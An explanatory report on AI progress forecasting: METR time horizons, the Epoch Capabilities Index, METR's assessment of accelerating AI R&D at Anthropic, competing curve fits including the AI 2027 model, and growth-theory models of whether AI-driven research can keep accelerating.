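| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
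| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first five rows predate METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12 hours literally. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months.

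By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR marked all estimates above that length as unreliable. At a doubling every 131 days, the interval for Mythos Preview covers about a year of progress.

METR also relies on estimates for the lengths of most of its longest tasks. As of January 2026, it had successfully timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR, Thomas Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If METR had overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the latest horizons would be roughly twice their true values. The doubling time since GPT-4 would then be a little over five months instead of four and a half. Growth would still be rapid,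 but the recent acceleration would look weaker.

After adding Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR published no more estimates on this set of tasks for at least several months, although new models had come out. It resumed on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. But systems did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

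AI may progress faster on tasks that a program can grade, because companies can train systems on them by trial and error. Kwa reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This gap in ability does not necessarily mean that growth rates differ, and METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the growth rates differ as well. Naam compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A widening gap would seriously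 weaken forecasts based on the chart, but four months at one company is too short to establish a trend.

### Does every doubling mean the same?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rises at a fairly steady rate with each doubling.

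Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on task families they had left out of the fit, and it predicted success better than a standard METR-style curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

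They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and one of their results partly supports METR's chart. When they plotted their estimates of each system's ability, corresponding to α in the formula, and rescaled them to match METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

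While a system's horizon is crossing the flat stretch, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot, so steady progress can look like a sudden acceleration. This could mislead forecasts. If there were another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks or months, horizons would lengthen suddenly without AI improving any faster, and if there were a steep stretch, they would stall. Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of up to only about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship continues beyond that. A forecast of month-long horizons depends on that assumption.

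### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score without using how long tasks take humans. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI system together from their results. If a system does well on benchmarks where most others do badly, its capability score rises. Because many systems have taken several of the same tests, the model can place a saturated benchmark and its harder replacement on one scale.

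That solves the problem of joining old tests to new ones, but the units have no everyday meaning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 152 to 158. The zero point is arbitrary, so that score doesn't mean the model is twice as capable as one that scores 77. The index can't show exponential growth the way a time horizon can. It behaves more like α in the worked example, where equal steps of ability correspond to doublings of the horizon. It can still show whether scores are rising faster than before.

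Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its record as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to a shift towards training by trial and error. The timing makes it plausible that one new method produced a lasting gain, though Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also tests curves on which progress speeds up continuously.

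The two estimates agree in direction but differ in size. They aren't fully independent, since both measure many of the same AI systems. Neither covers much work that a program can't easily grade.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported a further acceleration, this time at a single company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

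The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the higher figure may be more accurate.

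METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with the research, but calls this judgment very uncertain. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. AI still could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

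Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's access makes the report stronger evidence than a company's description of itself, but readers still have to take the 80% largely on trust.

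METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### A one-off rise or continuing acceleration?

After a year in which AI improves twice as fast as before, progress could follow very different paths. The table measures progress in units of one year's improvement at the old pace.

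| What happened | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Lasting rise to twice the pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Pace doubles again every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |

If one unit is a fixed number of doublings of the time horizon, the time horizon still grows exponentially after a lasting rise in pace, but with a shorter doubling time. Its growth stays super-exponential only if the pace keeps rising.

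*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's gain could be a temporary jump if Anthropic trained it with more computing power than its usual trend. METR's report is evidence against a jump explaining all of the faster progress. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit the points well. Such a split is easy to find by eye in a handful of points, so the replot mainly shows that the published data allow a lasting speedup of less than 1.9 times.

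The speed-ups of 2024 and 2025–26 together look more like continuing acceleration than either does alone. METR measures the second from a baseline that starts in March 2024, about when Epoch AI dates the first, so the two estimates can be multiplied. Two speed-ups of 1.9 times would put progress at Anthropic at about 3.6 times the pace of 2022–24, or 2.7 times using METR's estimate for all developers. These figures are rough because the two indexes differ. The speed-ups may also have different causes, as better training methods could explain the first and AI's help with research most of the second.

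If AI assistance caused the doubled pace, even maintaining that pace requires more and more assistance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour is needed. Suppose that more computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods have to contribute three. Research on methods also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiments don't grow any faster, tripling research output takes nine times the labour. Cotra is uncertain about the speed-up in methods and puts it at two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labour.

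Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, but says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about 12. If this multiplier stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace. If it grew faster than new ideas became harder to find, progress would keep accelerating. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation would then reach superintelligence within a year.

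Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. That leaves compounding possible, but one year of data can't establish it. A second year could, because the three histories in the table give one, two and four units of progress in year two, and an estimate as precise as METR's, with its interval from 1.5 to 2.8, would distinguish them.

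## Which curve fits AI progress

Since 2025, forecasters have fitted hyperbolic, logistic and several other curves to METR's time horizons, often using the same dozen or so AI systems. Their forecasts have ranged from horizons becoming infinite in November 2025 to horizons never exceeding a few hours.

### A hyperbola that ended in November 2026

There was some reason to try a hyperbola, because the doubling time of the horizon seemed to be shrinking. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Soon after GPT-5 came out that month, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted this curve to METR's data:

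time horizon = A / (T − t)^q

T is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite, A sets the scale, and q is a power the forecaster chooses. This is the power equation again, with a feedback exponent of 1/q. The curve reaches infinity on 6 November 2025 with q = 1, on 6 May 2026 with q = 2, and on 15 November 2026 with q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. All three dates have passed, and the best systems still did some work badly in METR's November 2026 tests.

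A reader had shown long before then that the evidence for the hyperbola was unsound. The post reported a total squared error of 0.21 for a hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for an exponential. The reader checked the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the raw values. Fitting to logarithms allowed the exponential to miss the longest horizons by many minutes, and errors on those horizons made up almost all of the score.

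| How the curves were fitted | Error of the hyperbola (q = 2) | Error of the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola on raw values, exponential on logarithms | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| Both on raw values | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Both on logarithms | 6.9 | 1.29 |

When the two curves are fitted the same way, the exponential fits better in both cases. A correction to the post accepted this result and said that the idea still seemed well motivated but had no support from the data so far.

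The choice of q was a second weakness. The hyperbola's fit improved as q rose, up to 40, but the author stopped at 3, partly because such powers are usually close to 1 in physics, and partly from a belief that AI able to do month-long tasks would be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. As q rises, the feedback exponent falls towards zero and the hyperbola turns into an exponential, so even before anyone corrected the code, a curve close to an exponential fit the data better. Each increase of 1 in q also delayed the predicted infinity by about six and a half months, which would put it in the mid-2040s at q = 40.

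The reader who found the error thought an exponential was a decent choice for short forecasts but advised extreme caution beyond that, and didn't claim to have established exponential growth. A doubly exponential curve looked almost identical to the exponential over the record but predicted much faster growth afterwards. An S-curve predicted much slower growth and had a lower error than the exponential, partly because it had an extra parameter.

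### A logistic past its midpoint

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) soon gave the S-curve a more prominent defence. It fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit put it far in the future.

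The ceiling appears only on a chart, but a logistic reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. On METR's original scale, OpenAI's o3, released shortly before the midpoint, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, and GPT-5, released shortly after it, had one of 2.3 hours. The ceiling was therefore somewhere between three and four and a half hours.

The logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. As in the LessWrong post, the errors were measured on raw values even though METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms, but Ge and colleagues noticed the mismatch and warned that the comparison was unfair. Errors on raw values are also a poor guide to how well a curve fits the early years, since a miss of five minutes is nearly as large as GPT-4's entire horizon.

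The next systems exceeded the ceiling. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by half, so a fair conversion raises the ceiling to between five and seven hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is still compatible with the adjusted ceiling. For Mythos Preview, a few months later, the lower end was 8.5 hours, which is above it.

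Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this logistic first in a list of slowdowns that forecasters announced too early, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, argues that growth has to level off eventually, but not necessarily when someone is analysing it. He had a forecast of his own at stake as a co-author of *AI 2027*, but the logistic did fail in the way Sandberg and colleagues had described, with a midpoint close to the present and a ceiling not far above the latest data.

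Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown, which doesn't depend on that one curve. They split the horizon into two parts that multiply each other:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from larger models and more data, while reasoning ability comes from the newer training that produced reasoning models. Each follows a separate logistic curve. If one levels off while the other rises quickly, their product can look like a single steady exponential, much as Kurzweil's chain of S-curves does. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth continues only if researchers keep finding advances as important as reasoning.

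The two-part model's forecast nearly matched METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. It was probably too low even before then. Doubling GPT-5's revised horizon every seven months gives about 11 hours by July 2026, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours that spring. The idea behind the model could still be right, since a further advance, such as AI's help with research, may have arrived in time to keep the product growing.

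Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that forecasts from this record are fragile. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that data alone could not rule out either view. Their own curve fit the data well but soon failed, which supports their point about fragility. They also argued that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, but the next few systems kept to the fast trend, which counts against that claim. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a more definite title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in the abstract.

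### Four trends with the same fit

A third analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the problem of unequal fitting by treating every curve alike. It uses a type of model developed for school examinations, in which each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty. The model estimates the abilities and difficulties together with a trend in ability over time.

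The analysis compared four trends in ability. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic trend and the power-law trend, as fitted, both make growth super-exponential, but neither ever makes the horizon infinite. The fourth trend levels off. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, and their stated probabilities were about equally accurate. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches two horizons, with 95% intervals.

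| Trend in ability | One-month tasks, 50% success | One-month tasks, 80% success | 125-year tasks, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Oct 2030 | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Power-law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2029 | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Jan 2029 | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

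The 125-year figure is a threshold for AI that could take over all coding at an AI company. The three rising trends differ by ten months on one-month tasks and by two and a half years on 125-year tasks. None of the intervals allows for the possibility that its trend is wrong, so the interval for the linear trend leaves out the saturating trend entirely.

The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, a limitation noted in the analysis itself. In the discussion below the post, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

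The dates for 80% success are the least certain. They refer to a task picked at random from those of a given length, and very hard tasks lower the average success rate. The post therefore said METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's staff replied that their simpler method already reflects the spread in difficulty, and the post's author withdrew the claim that METR measures success only on typical tasks. The statistician's version of the model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement affects the predicted date when each trend reaches a one-month horizon, but has no bearing on which trend is right.

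The analysis also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. Its method starts with a range of plausible dates for the singularity and narrows it as the data favour some dates over others. The range hardly narrowed, so the data contained almost no information about whether or when such a singularity would occur.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), a half-joking exercise by the programmer Cam Pedersen, had the same problem. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas with a shared end date to five measures: scores on the MMLU test, the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The best shared date was always the last one the search allowed, because a hyperbola that ends far in the future is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted the data well.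 Only the number of papers curved towards a date of its own, in 2034. Pedersen later corrected three wrong test scores that a reader had pointed out, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people grew increasingly excited about them. The claim about excitement fairly describes the one curve that bent, but the claim about constant improvement is less secure. Pedersen had converted the text-per-dollar figures to logarithms, so a straight line there means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the coding measure had only two data points.

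### The super-exponential curve in *AI 2027*

If the record doesn't show which trend is right, a forecaster has to choose one for other reasons. The best-known example is the timelines model published alongside *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, though its median dates were later.

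The simpler version of the model extends METR's 80% horizon until it is long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. It starts from 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of about four and a half months. In 45% of the simulations growth was super-exponential, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are then 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 45 months:

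total time = first doubling time / (1 − 0.9)

Under this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even before the model allows for AI speeding up research. The feedback exponent in the power equation is only about 0.15. Small changes in the assumption move the date a lot. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in 90 months, and if each took 15% less, in 30 months.

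In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the formula above doesn't contain the starting horizon, so starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes still gives an infinite horizon on the same day. Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data that were almost indistinguishable over the period the data covered. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

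The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that many curves fit. It replied that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is a good answer to the nanosecond example. If we work the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, and the curve would take more than 160 years to reach infinity. The reply doesn't settle the choice of 10%, which remains a judgment.

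The AI Futures Project gave two reasons for expecting super-exponential growth. The first comes from the definition of the horizon. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must become infinite at a finite date. An infinite horizon is possible, unlike an infinite population, because it doesn't require infinite ability. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), where α is ability and β is how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, so the horizon becomes infinite when β reaches zero. But the argument depends on the assumption that such an AI will arrive, and it can't be used to predict when growth would start to depart from an exponential. The group accepted that this might happen only shortly before the horizon became infinite, though it expected to see signs earlier.

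The second reason is that long tasks depend on a shared set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that learns these for a 1,000-year task would need little more for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require a lot of separate knowledge. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, made guesses from his own coding experience, which implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. The idea is reasonable, but nobody has measured it at those lengths, and titotal expected the opposite, because AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

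The critique did uncover a clear error. The model assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between those points, the code used 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9. When run backwards, the faulty version implied that AI had slowed research in 2022. Correcting this error alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections from titotal, another critic and the authors moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

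A widely shared graph was also wrong. It showed METR's data with a rising curve that many readers took for the model's output. The curve came from a separate, simplified calculation, and a coding error made it steeper in 2025 than intended. The authors apologized and pointed out that the steeper curve was harder for new systems to match, so the error had not made their forecast look better than it should have.

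### From time horizons to a forecast of 2027

The group's dates moved later, then earlier again. The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would give up all its human software engineers to keep, and a superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for research staff.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
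| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

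By August the group had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and that people disagreed strongly about whether growth was super-exponential. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so his estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

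This avoids the dispute over curves but relies on an equally uncertain measurement. METR's own study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4. If the true figure in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives a date a year later.

Three months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Yearly gains on the company's capability index had risen from about 15 points to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, because the pace was 1.9 times the old one and METR attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI. That speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given it a less than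 4% chance.

All the authors of the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They reached these conclusions by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
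| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or both. METR's estimate with all developers included was 1.4, and the same 80% share would then give a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. The last method also discards nearly all of the model's simulated futures and relies on the few that happened to match. A result that was so unlikely under the model could also mean that the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues said they had not worked out why the model had given it such a low probability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes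 other forecasters who moved their dates after the same METR report, so their views are not independent confirmation either.

The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they imply. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) noted that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He calculated that if this computing power grew at twice its usual trend, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for everything else.

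He also doubted the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, which he found hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models. He calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI's question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, so this figure excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

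His other main objection is to the forecast that, after the superhuman researcher, AI will soon surpass experts in every field. This assumes that skill at AI research carries over quickly to everything else, but Tadepalli thinks progress might depend on data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, and its report contains no evidence on how quickly that skill carries over. The chance of 35% to 65% therefore depends much more on the group's model than the forecast of a superhuman researcher does.

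## Growth theory and whether acceleration can continue

Unlike a curve fitted to past data, a model of what causes growth can show when the trend will stop, because it includes the conditions the growth depends on. In Kremer's model, for example, more people produce more ideas, which raise output and so support more people. This loop required higher output to lead to more births, and when that stopped in the twentieth century, population growth stopped accelerating. In the corresponding loop for AI, better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop can sustain acceleration depends on how fast research gets harder and which tasks AI can't do.

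### Jones's equation for new ideas

Economists who study the loop usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the form that Ord uses, it is:

yearly increase in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The power λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress a year, because many of them pursue the same ideas or get in one another's way. The power β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

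growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, this is the power equation with a feedback exponent of −β, so growth slows as technology improves. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses λ = 1 and β = 3, taken from Bloom's study of research productivity. Each doubling of technology then cuts the growth rate by a factor of eight. If technology is growing by 2% a year when the number of researchers stops rising, the next doubling takes 117 years, instead of the 35 it would take at a constant 2%, and the one after that takes more than 900.

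Growth has not slowed this much because the number of researchers has kept rising. The growth rate stays constant if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that:

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or by about 4.3% a year. With the same λ and β, the formula gives technology growth of 1.4% a year. In this model, exponential progress comes from exponential growth in the research workforce and ends when the workforce stops growing.

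### When AI does the research

AI could remove that limit, because a company can run more copies of a program much faster than a country can train scientists. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A now stand for AI's efficiency, the amount of research work it does per unit of computing power. With C units of computing power, the workforce is L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

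If computing power is fixed, the feedback exponent is λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if β is larger. Economists often express this as the ratio λ/β, the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for growth to be hyperbolic.

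The table shows one case on each side of the line and an exponential case between them. In all three, λ is 0.8 and efficiency initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year.

| Year | β = 0.6 (returns 1.33) | β = 0.8 (returns 1) | β = 1 (returns 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | Infinite | 148 | 32 |

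With β = 0.6, the feedback exponent is 0.2, so efficiency becomes infinite after 1/(0.2 × 1) = 5 years. With β = 1, the growth rate falls by half over the same five years, though AI still becomes 32 times as efficient. After the first year, efficiency in the two cases differs by only about a fifth, and few measurements of AI efficiency are accurate enough to tell them apart.

Growth in computing power makes the two sides even harder to tell apart. If β is 1 but the computing power used for research grows by 50% a year, growth in efficiency rises from 100% to 176% a year within five years, then levels off at 200%. A company's progress could therefore speed up for years without the company being on the explosive side of the line. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with either side.

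Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because A measures only how cheaply AI does the work. He regards the equation as a rough lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes its successors smarter.

### Current estimates

Nobody can observe λ or β directly. But over a period when research staff and efficiency both grew steadily, the formula for constant growth gives their ratio: λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts these rates at 92% and 86% a year, compounded continuously, for a ratio of 1.07. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so it includes both cases in the table above. He also collects earlier estimates for several kinds of software:

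| Basis of the estimate | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's pooled figure | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the growth of efficiency, for which Tadepalli pools four estimates. The falling price of running AI at a fixed score on a science test implies growth of 117% a year. The falling amount of computing needed to train a system to a fixed standard implies 99% for language and 92% for image recognition. The fourth estimate, only 9%, comes from researchers who retrained old AI designs with and without particular improvements. They found that most of the gain since 2012 came from changes that help more as AI systems get larger. If those gains depend on ever larger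 training runs, they won't continue with fixed computing power. The 9% figure alone would put the returns to research at about 0.1, far below the threshold.

Cheaper AI labour isn't enough if some research tasks still need people. If people must do a tenth of the work on a project, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough. He uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's test set to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. The ratio for this condition, which must also exceed 1, is 3.45 at his main settings, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

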